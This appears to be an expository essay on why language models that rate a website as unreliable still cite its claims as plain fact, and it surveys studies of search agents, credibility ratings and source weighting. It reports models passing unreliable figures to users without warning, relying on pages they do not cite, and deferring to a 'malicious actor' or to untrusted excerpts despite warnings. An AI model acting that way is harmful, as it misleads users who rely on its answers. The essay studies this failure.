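# When language models fail to apply their own stated knowledge about source reliability

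## The problem and the systems in which it arises

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can often say correctly that a website is unreliable, but can then answer a question from that same website without a warning. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a certain health site is a good source of statistics, and the chatbot says no, because the site sells supplements and names neither its authors nor its sources. In a new conversation, the user asks what share of adults take magnesium tablets. The chatbot searches the web, finds only one relevant page, which is on the same site, and answers that 31 per cent of adults take them. It links to the page but does not warn the user about the figure.

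This mismatch is a knowledge-behaviour gap. The model's stated judgement of the source, which is what it says about the source's reliability when asked directly, does not control how it uses the source in a task. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) studied nearly the same situation experimentally and found the gap in models from that year.

### Models, retrieval and search agents

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. Its developer first trains it to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The model stores what it learns from them about the world, including what people think of particular newspapers and websites, in its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

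A model's context is the text available to it at a given moment. This includes the user's question, the conversation so far, any instructions from the company that runs the service, and any documents that software has added. The model draws on both its weights and this context. In the example, the low assessment of the health site's reliability comes from the weights, and the figure of 31 per cent comes from the context. A careful answer has to combine the two, but the model's basic design does not guarantee this.

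Retrieval means fetching documents from a collection or the web and placing them in the context before the model answers. In the simplest arrangement, software runs one search and pastes in the top results. A search agent is a model that chooses its own queries, opens pages and writes an answer with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces such an agent to three actions. The agent can search, which returns a list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetch the full text of one page; or stop. The model sees the result of each action before picking the next. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, one of the paper's agents took about 47 steps per question. Research agents run the same loop for longer and end with a report, and *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) distinguishes them from single-pass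 retrieval by this repetition.

Language models that search the web are in everyday use. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations that 613 people had donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the share of answers involving a web search had grown on all four.

In such a system, a citation is a link that the software attaches to part of the answer. In OpenAI's current search tool for developers, the record behind each link can include the page's address, its title, and where that part of the answer begins and ends, but it has no field for the page's quality.

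Later training includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, so that its output comes to resemble them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes how the company's first research agent learned to search, click, scroll and combine information from many websites through reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. A second model graded the agent's attempts against a known answer or a rubric, depending on the task. Such grading rewards careful handling of sources only when it changes the grade. An agent that copies a correct figure from an unreliable site receives full marks unless the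 rubric mentions sources.

### Where a judgement of a source could act

A search agent makes a series of choices between receiving a user's question and writing a cited sentence, and a judgment that a website is unreliable could affect any of them.

A model first has to decide whether to search. When Amani and colleagues gave the same 1,000 prompts to several models, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The agents in the study compressed long prompts into short queries, nearly all under about fifteen terms. They typically sent two to four queries per prompt. A model that rates supplement sellers as unreliable could word its queries to avoid them, for instance by adding the name of a national health survey.

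The model has no control over the list the search engine then returns, but developers have some. OpenAI lets them restrict a search to up to 100 domains, or block up to 100. Such a filter applies a person's judgement of sources, regardless of how the model would rate them.

Next the model chooses among the search results. In a 2025 passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, engineers at Anthropic wrote that their early research agents consistently chose content farms, sites built to rank highly in search engines, over "authoritative but less highly-ranked sources" such as academic PDFs. They reported that adding rules about source quality to the agents' instructions helped. A few general rules can hardly have taught the model which sites are content farms, so it probably had much of that knowledge already and was not using it. The rules may also have told it what the engineers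 counted as quality.

Opening a page gives the model more to judge by than a snippet does. The snippet for the magnesium page might contain only the figure, while the full page would show that the figure has no author, date or survey behind it. A model that doubted the number could open the page to look for the figure's source and then go to that source. OpenAI's tool lets reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer, open a page and search within it.

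If two pages conflict, the model's judgement of their reliability should decide which one counts for more. Yu and colleagues looked for failures at this step in 100 reports from each of two research agents. They found that an agent running on GPT-5 left a contradiction unaddressed or relied too heavily on one source in 10 reports, and an agent running on Step-3.5-Flash did so in 23. The overused source was often prominent or one the agent had found early. GPT-5 labelled the failures, so the counts are approximate.

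When only a poor source is available, the model can abstain, or decline to answer because the evidence is too weak. On a test of social stereotypes, OpenAI's 2025 research agent chose the correct answer 95 per cent of the time when the question had a clear one, but scored 63 per cent on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" was often correct and the model chose it too rarely. The test did not involve websites, but a tendency to avoid "unknown" would also make the model less likely to abstain when its only source is poor.

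A model that does answer has to choose how to word the claim. It could write "31 per cent of adults take magnesium tablets" or "a supplement retailer puts the share at 31 per cent but gives no source". Both contain the same number from the same page, but only the second gives the reader a reason to discount it. Choosing the wording is the easiest way for the model to apply its judgement of a source, since it needs no further search and withholds nothing from the user.

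The last choice is which pages to cite. OpenAI notes that the pages a model consults often outnumber the pages it cites. Amani and colleagues checked individual claims from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok against both sets of pages. Depending on the platform and setting, between 14 and 53 per cent of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. A respectable list of links is therefore weak evidence that the model kept poor sources out of the answer, since it may have used them without citing them.

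In some systems no single model makes all these choices. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a design in which separate reader agents inspect the documents and pass on short pieces of evidence with source identifiers. The system then inserts the citations and builds the reference list. A reader agent's doubts about a page reach the part of the system that writes the report only if the reader includes them in what it passes on.

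A lapse at an early stage does not always spoil the answer. An agent that has opened an unreliable page can still refuse to use it, or use it with a warning. Once the claim has its final wording, few chances remain to correct the lapse, and if the agent has not applied its judgement of the source by then, that judgement will not reach the user.

### Four causes of a bad citation

An answer that rests on a poor source looks the same to the reader whatever went wrong, but quite different failures can produce it.

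The model may not know that the source is poor. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) had models rate news sites and compared the ratings with a composite of established reliability scores. The correlation was 0.41, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so newer ones may do better, but a correlation of that size leaves room for many mistakes. A model that trusts a bad site because it mistakenly considers the site reliable is acting consistently with its own judgment.

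Alternatively, a model may cite a Reddit thread because its search returned little else. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, a query returned about 14 URLs on ChatGPT and between five and six on DeepSeek. Ten domains supplied 21 per cent of ChatGPT's results and 32 per cent of Grok's, with Reddit and YouTube dominating on both platforms.

Scarcity explains only part of the magnesium example. The model used a weak page because the search found no other, but that does not explain why it stated the figure as plain fact. It could have abstained or briefly noted the source's weakness, and neither response would have been a failure.

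Inattention is another possibility. Yu and colleagues describe agents that rely on snippets without opening the full page, and agents that retrieve useful evidence and then ignore it. On 100 BrowseComp questions, GPT-5-mini relied on unopened snippets in 20 cases and ignored useful evidence in 2. For MiroThinker-30B, a smaller open model built for search, the counts were 17 and 12. These agents missed content, but a model can miss the origin of a text in the same way, by taking a number from a snippet without registering the web address beside it. It may have a sound opinion of the site but not apply it, because nothing in the task prompted it to.

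In the remaining case, the model presents a claim as if its source were reliable, even though it can correctly rate the source as unreliable, has identified where the text comes from, and could instead use a better page, add a warning or decline to answer. Only this case is a knowledge-behaviour gap in the strict sense. The other three causes matter here mainly because they can be mistaken for it.

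These causes also call for different repairs. A model that misjudges websites needs better information about them, and one with too few sources to choose from needs a better search engine. An agent that skims needs to read more or to have the source's name displayed more prominently. These repairs may not change the behavior of a model that already judges the source correctly, sees it clearly labelled and has another option. Researchers can rarely identify the cause from a commercial product's log of bad citations, and several causes can operate at once. An experimenter can do better by asking the model to rate the source, placing a clearly labelled document in the context, and supplying either a better source or explicit permission to abstain.

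Inattention is the hardest of the three to rule out, because a model that misses a source label outwardly behaves the same as one that registers the label but doesn't use it. Even a chain of thought that mentions the source shows only that the model registered the name at some point.

### Why a correct judgement can mislead users

A search assistant may describe a source's reliability accurately and still fail to apply that knowledge when it answers questions. When this happens, users can be misled if they decide whether to rely on the assistant by asking it about a few sources they already know. Such a test measures what the model knows, not whether it uses that knowledge in its answers. A company choosing a model for its staff would make the same mistake if it relied on a quiz about websites.

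Users appear to care whether a model takes source reliability into account. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 American users of language models, matched to the national population by age and sex. Most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, and most said they would trust and use a model less if it failed to do so. These are stated intentions, given after the researchers had explained the principle with an example, whereas users outside a survey would first have to notice the failure.

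At least one developer also sets a standard for how its models behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says that models should treat search results as material to evaluate and show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". A model that voiced this skepticism only when asked would not meet the standard.

Citations help less than they seem to. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that readers should treat a chatbot's citations as "further content to be checked rather than credentials to be trusted", since an invented reference looks exactly like a real one. Links to real pages of poor quality are also hard to spot, since a link to a supplement seller looks much like a link to a national statistics office. A user can open every link and judge each page, but the search agent was supposed to save them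 that work, and they would still miss claims taken from pages the answer doesn't cite.

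## What it means for a model to know that a source is unreliable

A model can know that a website is unreliable in three senses: it says so when asked, its internal activity encodes the information, or it gives the site's claims less weight. Although these usually go together in a careful person, a language model can know in one sense but not another, so researchers need a different test for each.

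Stated judgement is the easiest to test. A researcher asks in a fresh conversation how reliable the site is and records the answer.

To test for decodable information, researchers examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes a page. They can collect activations for many pages, half of them from unreliable sites, and train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input, to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also sorts new pages correctly, the activations contain information that correlates with unreliability, though the model may not use it.

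A model is disposed to discount a source if it tends to change its answer less for a claim from that source than for the same claim from a reliable one. A single answer is not enough to establish this, because it does not show how the model would have answered if the claim had been attributed to a different source.

Suppose that a model with no document in its context assigns a probability of 0.10 to "31 per cent" as the magnesium figure. That probability rises to 0.80 when the context contains a page from a national health survey, and to 0.78 when it contains the same page under the supplement seller's name. The model hardly discounts the seller, although it calls the seller unreliable when asked and a probe identifies the seller's pages without error. A second model might reply that it has no information about the seller, yet its probability might rise only to 0.25 when the page carries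 the seller's name. This model has the disposition to discount the seller without the stated judgement. In a third model, the probe might succeed only because shop pages are full of prices, while the model neither calls the seller unreliable nor discounts its claims.

The knowledge-behaviour gap involves only what a model says about a source's reliability and how it tends to use that source. Probes mainly help explain the gap, since they can help show whether information about the source was present in the model while it wrote its answer.

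### How accurate the stated judgements are

How often the gap can occur depends partly on how often the stated judgements are correct.

*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) is the largest comparison of models' ratings with those of experts. Its current version covers nine models of about 2024 from OpenAI, Meta and Google. The researchers gave each model only the domain names of 7,523 news sites, such as reuters.com, and asked it to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or to answer −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. They then compared the ratings with a composite of six sets of expert ratings. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average rank correlation with the experts was 0.50. The models agreed with one another much more closely, at 0.79.

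Some errors were mix-ups between organizations. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Among models from the same company, smaller ones made more mistakes of this kind, and larger ones more often declined to give a rating. Declining for lack of information is the better failure, because the model then has no judgement that it could fail to apply.

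Measured against the experts' ratings, seven of the nine models were also biased towards left-leaning outlets over right-leaning ones. GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant bias. When the prompt told the models that they identified as Republicans, all nine favoured right-leaning outlets instead. A model's stated judgement therefore depends partly on the prompt, and if it rates an outlet as unreliable in one role and reliable in another, it has no single judgement for its behaviour to match.

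Newer models have not obviously fixed the problem. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, using only its own knowledge, correctly sorted 56 per cent of 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. Half of the sites appeared only after the release of an older model, Llama 3.3, so GPT-5.5 may have had little information about them.

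A purpose-built system reached 92 per cent on the same sites without access to their names. It used Llama 3.3 to check each article against web search results and to look for propaganda and political bias, then fed the results to a simple classifier that gave recent articles more weight. The system had some advantage in this comparison, because its classifier had learned from the study's other sites how Media Bias/Fact Check, which produced the reference ratings, assigns them. GPT-5.5 had no such examples. Still, the articles evidently contained enough information to judge most of the sites, which GPT-5.5's memory lacked.

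Models agree with expert ratings much more closely on famous outlets. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) had three open models rate 47 American and German outlets, and found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 with Media Bias/Fact Check. Opinion surveys ask the public about these outlets, so the training data probably contained many descriptions of them. The models may also have memorised the expert ratings. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, named one of the study's data sources in 1.8 per cent of its explanations, most often Media Bias/Fact Check.

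Models can also wrongly reject reliable sources more often than they accept unreliable ones. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. The models identified between 85 and 97 per cent of the unreliable outlets, but Llama 4 Maverick also rated 35 per cent of the reliable ones as unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32 per cent. This error was most common for right-leaning outlets. More than a quarter of Llama 4 Maverick's "unreliable" verdicts were wrong by NewsGuard's standard. If such a model later cites an outlet it has rated unreliable, the mistake may therefore be in the rating rather than the citation.

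There is little evidence from outside the United States and Europe. Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, repeated Yang and Menczer's design with nine models and 20 popular outlets. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.45 with those of local experts, compared with 0.72 among the models. Six models gave higher ratings to outlets they associated with the Awami League, a political party. But the 32 experts included journalism students, and the experts' average scores for the outlets all lay between 0.60 and 1. Small differences of opinion can lower a correlation in such a narrow range, so the result is weak evidence on whether the models could tell a good Bangladeshi newspaper from a very bad one.

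Expert ratings of sources can differ from one another and go out of date. Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard largely agree, with a correlation of 0.81 in a comparison that Eldifrawi and colleagues cite. But *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) found only a loose match between Wikipedia editors' list of rated sources and an index based on Media Bias/Fact Check. It also points out that a source's reliability can change over time. A model that disagrees with one list may agree with another. The best sources for demonstrating a knowledge-behaviour gap are therefore those on which the model and several expert lists agree, with that agreement checked for each source.

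### Reputation, source and claim

An accurate rating of a source doesn't show what the model is judging or on what grounds. Some distinctions from research on human credibility judgements help here, and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) applies several of them to language models.

In 1999, Fogg and Tseng distinguished presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions about a source, from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report about it. A model that has never encountered the magnesium site's name can still presume that shops exaggerate the benefits of what they sell. Its view of Reuters probably rests more on reputation. Schuster and colleagues invented newspapers, government agencies and usernames so that the models could not have read about them beforehand. Yang and Menczer's test used real domain names, so it cannot separate presumption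 from reputation.

A reputation can also be wrong, and a model trained on public text may well inherit the mistake. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), non-expert annotators marked about 95 per cent of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy, while journalism experts rejected 30 per cent of them.

Schuster and colleagues also follow Hovland and Weiss, who in 1951 studied the credibility of the source as distinct from that of the message. A reader can doubt the magnesium figure because a supplement seller published it, or because 31 per cent sounds too high. Similarly, a model that rejects an absurd claim from an unreliable site may be reacting only to the absurdity, so the rejection is not evidence that it discounts the site. Tests of whether a model discounts unreliable sources therefore keep the claim the same and change the name of the source.

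An outlet's general reliability is also different from the truth of any one claim it publishes. NewsGuard's journalists score each site on nine criteria, and *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses the scores to study social media, cautions that they do not measure the accuracy of individual articles. One criterion is whether a site discloses its owners, so a site can lose points without publishing anything false. A low-rated outlet can also publish an article that a search agent could rely on without error. Media Bias/Fact Check gives Fox News low credibility, but the only Fox News article in Eldifrawi and colleagues' data was factual and neutral, so their system rated the outlet highly.

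Reliability also varies with the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues give the example of Drugs.com, which is more credible about drugs than about films. The supplement seller may also be a good source for the price of its own tablets. Source reliability is therefore best understood as how often a source's claims of a given kind are true. A model can call a site unreliable in general and still accept some of its claims without being inconsistent.

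In at least one artificial setting, models trust the same source more on some kinds of claim than on others. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a 20-week log in which one villager forecast the river level correctly 18 times and a second villager did so 10 times. On new river forecasts, all six models gave the better forecaster more credence, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. Five of them extended this trust to claims about hidden natural causes, such as goat pens causing a summer fever, but extended almost none of it when the same villager blamed spirits. This uneven trust need not be an error, because skill at forecasting a river is poor evidence of knowledge about spirits. But an experimenter who asked for one overall rating of the villager, and then tested the model only on claims about spirits, could mistake it for a knowledge-behaviour gap.

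### The objection that models only repeat a reputation

A sceptic can deny that there is any knowledge here for the model's behaviour to follow. The argument runs:

1. When a model rates a source, it reproduces what its training data contain about that source's reputation.
2. Reproducing a reputation is not assessing a source, and a model can do it without any grasp of why the source is unreliable.
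3. Only something that has assessed a source can fail to act on its assessment.
4. So a model that calls a site unreliable and then relies on it has not failed to apply knowledge. It has continued two texts in two different ways.

There is fair evidence that models rely on a source's reputation. When Loru and colleagues replaced the homepage text with the bare web address, the models did nearly as well. Gemini's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 for a perfect result, was 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage text. GPT scored 0.77 and 0.79. Loru and colleagues coined the word "epistemia" for the illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible wording replaces verification. Yang and Menczer similarly suspect that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data. Overlapping training data would also explain why models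 from rival companies agree with one another more than with the experts.

Models cannot be relying on reputation alone, though. Gemini benefited somewhat from reading the page, and in Eldifrawi and colleagues' system, Llama 3.3 produced useful assessments from articles whose publishers it could not identify. Models seem to fall back on reputation when simply asked about a familiar outlet, but they can assess content when a procedure requires it.

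Even if a model only repeats a source's reputation, it is harder to defend the claim that the model knows nothing about the source. Most people who know that a certain tabloid is unreliable have never checked its stories. They heard it from others, some of whom had checked, and we would not normally say that they know nothing about the tabloid. But they cannot tell when the reputation is out of date or unfair, and neither can a model that only repeats reputations. That is a reason to test the model's judgements against better evidence, though the correct ones still have some value.

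The idea that a model can fail to heed only an assessment it really holds raises a disputed question about what belief is. On a dispositional view, believing something is largely a matter of being ready to act and reason as if it were true. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but behave as if they were not, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). He argues that it is not quite right to say either that they hold the belief or that they lack it. A model that criticises a site and then relies on it would be a similar in-between case, if models have beliefs at all. On this view, "knowledge" may be too strong a word for what the model has.

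Users don't need to answer that question. Someone who gets the magnesium figure without a warning is worse informed than they needed to be, whichever theory of belief is correct.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that when a prompt told models to evaluate a source's reliability first, the models' answers depended more on how reliable the source was. A sceptic can reply that the model was merely continuing a text that already contained a warning. But the model wrote that warning itself, without new information about the source, and it improved the answer, so the finding is still useful to developers.

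### Behaviour that follows reliability without a statement

A model's behaviour can also reflect a source's reliability when no text has described the source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) produced this effect in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters.

The training data contained short definitions that linked meaningless aliases to famous people, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition carried one of two random strings, which stood in for the names of two sources. Definitions with one string always matched the questions and answers and definitions with the other never did, but nothing in the data described either string as reliable or unreliable. In a second round, the model was trained only on new definitions,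 with no questions to check them against. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model's answers agreed more often with the definitions from the source that had been right before. The difference was small but held up over 20 repetitions with fresh aliases and strings.

The model had thus acquired a disposition to learn less from the unreliable source, but the researchers could not find matching information in its activations. After the first round, they trained a linear probe, the simplest kind, on the activations for a question about an alias, and it could not identify which string had come with that alias's definition. The probe succeeded when they trained the model on definitions that put the alias before the string. A more elaborate probe might have worked in both cases, but the result shows that a model can have a disposition even when a standard probe cannot decode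 the matching information.

When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a brand-new string than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. Given this result, it would be an overstatement to say that the model trusted the better source.

The effect also concerns what a model absorbs in training, which is different from how it uses text in its context. When the researchers put the definitions into the prompt with the question, the model used them, but the learned difference between the sources did not appear. A search agent reads the supplement seller's page in its context, so it could have absorbed very little from such sites during training and still copy figures from one that a search returns.

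## What acting on that knowledge would require

A model that knows a source is unreliable should sometimes still use it. Someone with nothing else to go on can learn something from a site that gets only half its figures right. Judging whether a model relied too heavily on such a site requires a measure of how much weight the site deserves. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) derive one from Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability given new evidence.

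### The Bayesian standard

Suppose a model answering a four-option question gives option C a probability of 40 per cent before it sees any source. A source then names C as the answer. This source is right with probability r, and when it is wrong it picks one of the three wrong options at random.

If C is correct, the source names it with probability r. If C is wrong, the source names it with probability (1 − r)/3, because it must make an error, with probability 1 − r, and then pick C from three wrong options. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 3r/(1 − r), which is how many times as likely the source is to name C when C is correct as when it is wrong.

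Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of C by this ratio. The odds are the probability of C divided by the combined probability of the alternatives, so they start at 40/60, or two thirds. If the source is right 90 per cent of the time, the ratio is 27 and the odds rise to 18, which is a probability of about 95 per cent. If it is right 25 per cent of the time, which is no better than a random guess, the ratio is 1 and C stays at 40 per cent. If it is right only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is one third and C falls to about 18 per cent, because a source that does worse than a random guess gives the model a reason to doubt whatever answer it names.

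Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, because it turns multiplication into addition. The source adds log(3r/(1 − r)), which with natural logarithms is 3.30, 0 or −1.10 in the three examples, whatever probability the model started with. A model that already gave C 90 per cent should move to 99.6 per cent when the 90-per-cent source says C. This change is much smaller in percentage points than the one from 40 to 95, but it is also 3.30 in log-odds. Researchers can therefore average the shifts over many questions and compare the average with a single number.

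In the magnesium example from the previous section, the survey's page raised the probability of "31 per cent" from 0.10 to 0.80, a shift of 3.58 in log-odds. With the supplement seller's name on the same page, the shift was still 3.46. In the model that did discount the seller, the probability rose only to 0.25, a shift of 1.10.

The weight a source deserves depends on the number of options as well as on its accuracy, r. With K options, the ratio becomes (K − 1)r/(1 − r). A source that is right half the time provides no evidence on a yes-or-no question, but it triples the odds of its answer when there are four options and multiplies them by nine when there are ten.

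The formula assumes that the source's errors are random, but a real website's errors seldom are. A supplement seller has a motive to exaggerate how many people take supplements. If it would publish a high figure whatever the truth, a high figure from it is almost no evidence. If the same seller admitted that most adults need no magnesium tablets, that claim would deserve more weight than the seller's general record suggests. In such cases the model has to estimate the underlying ratio directly, by comparing how likely the source would be to publish the claim if it were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

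### How two small models used a stated accuracy

Guo and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, against the standard. For each model they chose 200 questions from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and picked one option per question without regard to whether it was correct. They sampled at least 200 answers per question to estimate how often the model chose that option unaided. They then told the model that an independent predictor had chosen the option, that the predictor was right with a given probability, and that it otherwise chose at random among the wrong options. Only the stated accuracy varied between conditions. The models wrote out their reasoning before every answer.

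The table gives the average change in the log-odds of the predictor's option.

| Declared accuracy | Shift under the standard | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +3.30 | +1.68 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |
| 100% | +∞ | +4.41 | +2.10 |

Raising the predictor's declared accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have added 5.89 to the log-odds of the option it named, but it added only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Without a hint, each model chose that option about 49 per cent of the time. When a predictor with 25 per cent accuracy, which is no better than chance, named the option, Qwen chose it 85 per cent of the time and Gemma 72 per cent. Even when the models were told that the predictor was never right, which rules the option out, Qwen chose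 it 79 per cent of the time and Gemma 73 per cent.

Running the formula backwards shows roughly how accurate a predictor would have to be to justify each model's shifts. The declared accuracies ran from 0 to 100 per cent, but Gemma's shifts would suit a source that is right 60 to 73 per cent of the time, and Qwen's would suit one that is right about 71 to 96 per cent of the time. At a declared accuracy of 95 per cent, Qwen's shift almost matches the standard, so a researcher who tested it only with accurate sources would have concluded that it weighed sources well.

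Doubt about the prompt would have to be extreme to justify these shifts. Some doubt may be reasonable, because there is little obvious reason to mention a predictor that is never right. But Gemma would have to assign a probability of about 72 per cent to the description being false and the predictor being right nine times in ten. A habit of following hints seems a more plausible explanation, and Guo and colleagues produced such a habit in a toy model by rewarding it for following hints.

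When the prompt said that a professor thought the answer was *not* C, the log-odds of C fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, so both models were able to move away from an option. A predictor that is right 5 per cent of the time also gives evidence against the option it chooses, but the model has to infer this from the predictor's accuracy, and on average neither model did.

Describing the source in words had more effect than giving its accuracy. In another test, with 800 questions per model, Guo and colleagues attributed the suggestion to the user's dog, to a professor, or to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The dog's suggestion raised the log-odds by 2.40 in Qwen and 2.08 in Gemma, and the professor's by 3.86 and 3.42. The malicious actor's raised them by about 0.44 in both models, enough to take option C in the example from 40 to 51 per cent. This increase is much smaller than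 the others, but the log-odds should have fallen, because someone who knows the answer and wants to mislead will avoid naming it. In its reasoning, a model sometimes rejected the suggestion because of the stated intent and sometimes took it for an instruction.

Some cases are also much worse than the average. When the malicious actor named a wrong option, Qwen became about 6 percentage points more likely to choose it on randomly selected questions, and 19 points more likely on the 20% of questions where a friend's suggestion had swayed Qwen most.

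In a further test resembling web search, Guo and colleagues put the professor's or the dog's suggestion inside an excerpt that the prompt presented as coming from an external question-and-answer page. This increased the shift the dog caused in Gemma from 1.91 to 3.18 but made little difference to Qwen. They then added a warning before the excerpt that the text was untrusted and that the model should not rely on the suggested answer. The warning reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, leaving shifts of about 1.0 to 2.1. Even the smallest of these would take option C from 40 to 64 per cent, whereas a model that followed the warning would have kept it at 40.

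Guo and colleagues chose very small models because the method needs hundreds of reasoned answers to every question, which would be expensive with a large model. Their numbers may not hold for the models behind commercial search assistants.

### Larger models respond very differently from one another

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested larger models with a cruder measure. In May 2026 they gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. For each question, they picked one wrong option and told the model, in separate prompts, that a source with 20, 50 or 90 per cent accuracy had chosen it. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without the hint.

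| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

A switch can be sound reasoning even though it always ends in a wrong answer. On a four-option question, a model should defer to a source that is right 90 per cent of the time unless it considers its own answer at least 27 times as probable as the source's. The four models together answered only about half of the questions correctly without a hint, so they were probably unsure of many of their correct answers. Gemma-4-31B's 58.6 per cent may therefore be close to the right response. GPT-5.4's 9.6 per cent could reflect confidence in its own answers or indifference to the stated accuracy. Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how probable the models considered each option,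 so we cannot tell which from their data.

The results for Qwen3-32B are harder to defend. It gave up more than a quarter of its answers to a source that is right 20 per cent of the time, but did not give up more to one that is right 90 per cent of the time. However sure it was of its answers, it should have given up more of them to the more reliable source.

The low figures for Claude and Gemma in the 20-per-cent column are not clear evidence of good judgement. The number of options varied between questions, and a source that is right 20 per cent of the time is worse than chance with four options but better than chance with ten. Models also sometimes change their answers for no good reason. Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often an irrelevant sentence led a model to the same wrong option, so rates of 1 or 2 per cent may be noise.

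All four models switched more often when the prompt attributed the wrong option to "a subject expert" than when it attributed it to a source that was right 90 per cent of the time. With the expert, Claude switched 37 per cent of the time, Gemma 66, GPT-5.4 17 and Qwen 37. The models may have assumed that an expert is right more than 90 per cent of the time, which would be a high rate for questions this hard, or they may have responded to the word "expert" itself. Ravikiran and Vohra tried only one wording for each source.

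They also switched off extended reasoning and asked for a single-letter answer, so a model could not say that an unnamed expert disagreed and that it would like to see the expert's argument. In a real conversation, that might be the best reply.

### Stated reliability and the model's own knowledge

In both studies, the researchers put the accuracy figures and warnings in the prompt, next to the question, so the model did not have to recall anything about a source or form an opinion of it. The studies therefore test whether models use reliability information they are given, not whether they use their own knowledge.

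A model could do well on these tests and still have a knowledge-behaviour gap. The supplement seller's page comes with no statement of how often the seller is right, so the model has to recall its low rating of the seller without a reminder. Conversely, a model might handle percentages badly but still discount a familiar tabloid about as much as it should.

The cases of the dog and the subject expert come closer to testing the model's own knowledge, since no prompt stated how well either does in exams. But neither study asked the models to rate dogs or experts, so there is no stated judgement to compare with their behaviour.

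To apply the standard to a model's own knowledge, a researcher has to get r from the model by asking how often a site is right about claims of the relevant kind. The credibility ratings described in the previous section cannot serve as r, because a rating of 0.3 out of 1 does not mean that 30 per cent of a site's claims are true. Models may answer such questions poorly, but a weaker requirement needs no exact figure. If a model rates one source as much more reliable than another, the same claim should change the model's answer more when it comes from the more reliable source.

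### Legitimate uses of unreliable sources

Someone who asks an exam question wants the correct option, but many real requests have a different aim. In those cases, a model can use a source it rates as unreliable without contradicting that rating.

Suppose a user asks how a state propaganda outlet explained a failed rocket launch. The outlet's own article is the best source, because it is almost perfectly reliable evidence of what the outlet published, even if the outlet has a poor record on rockets. A model that answers "the outlet blamed foreign sabotage" has weighed the source correctly. If it instead answers "the launch failed because of foreign sabotage", it is relying on the outlet for the cause of the failure, where the outlet's word deserves little weight. Writing that the outlet "revealed" sabotage makes the same mistake, because "revealed" implies that the sabotage happened.

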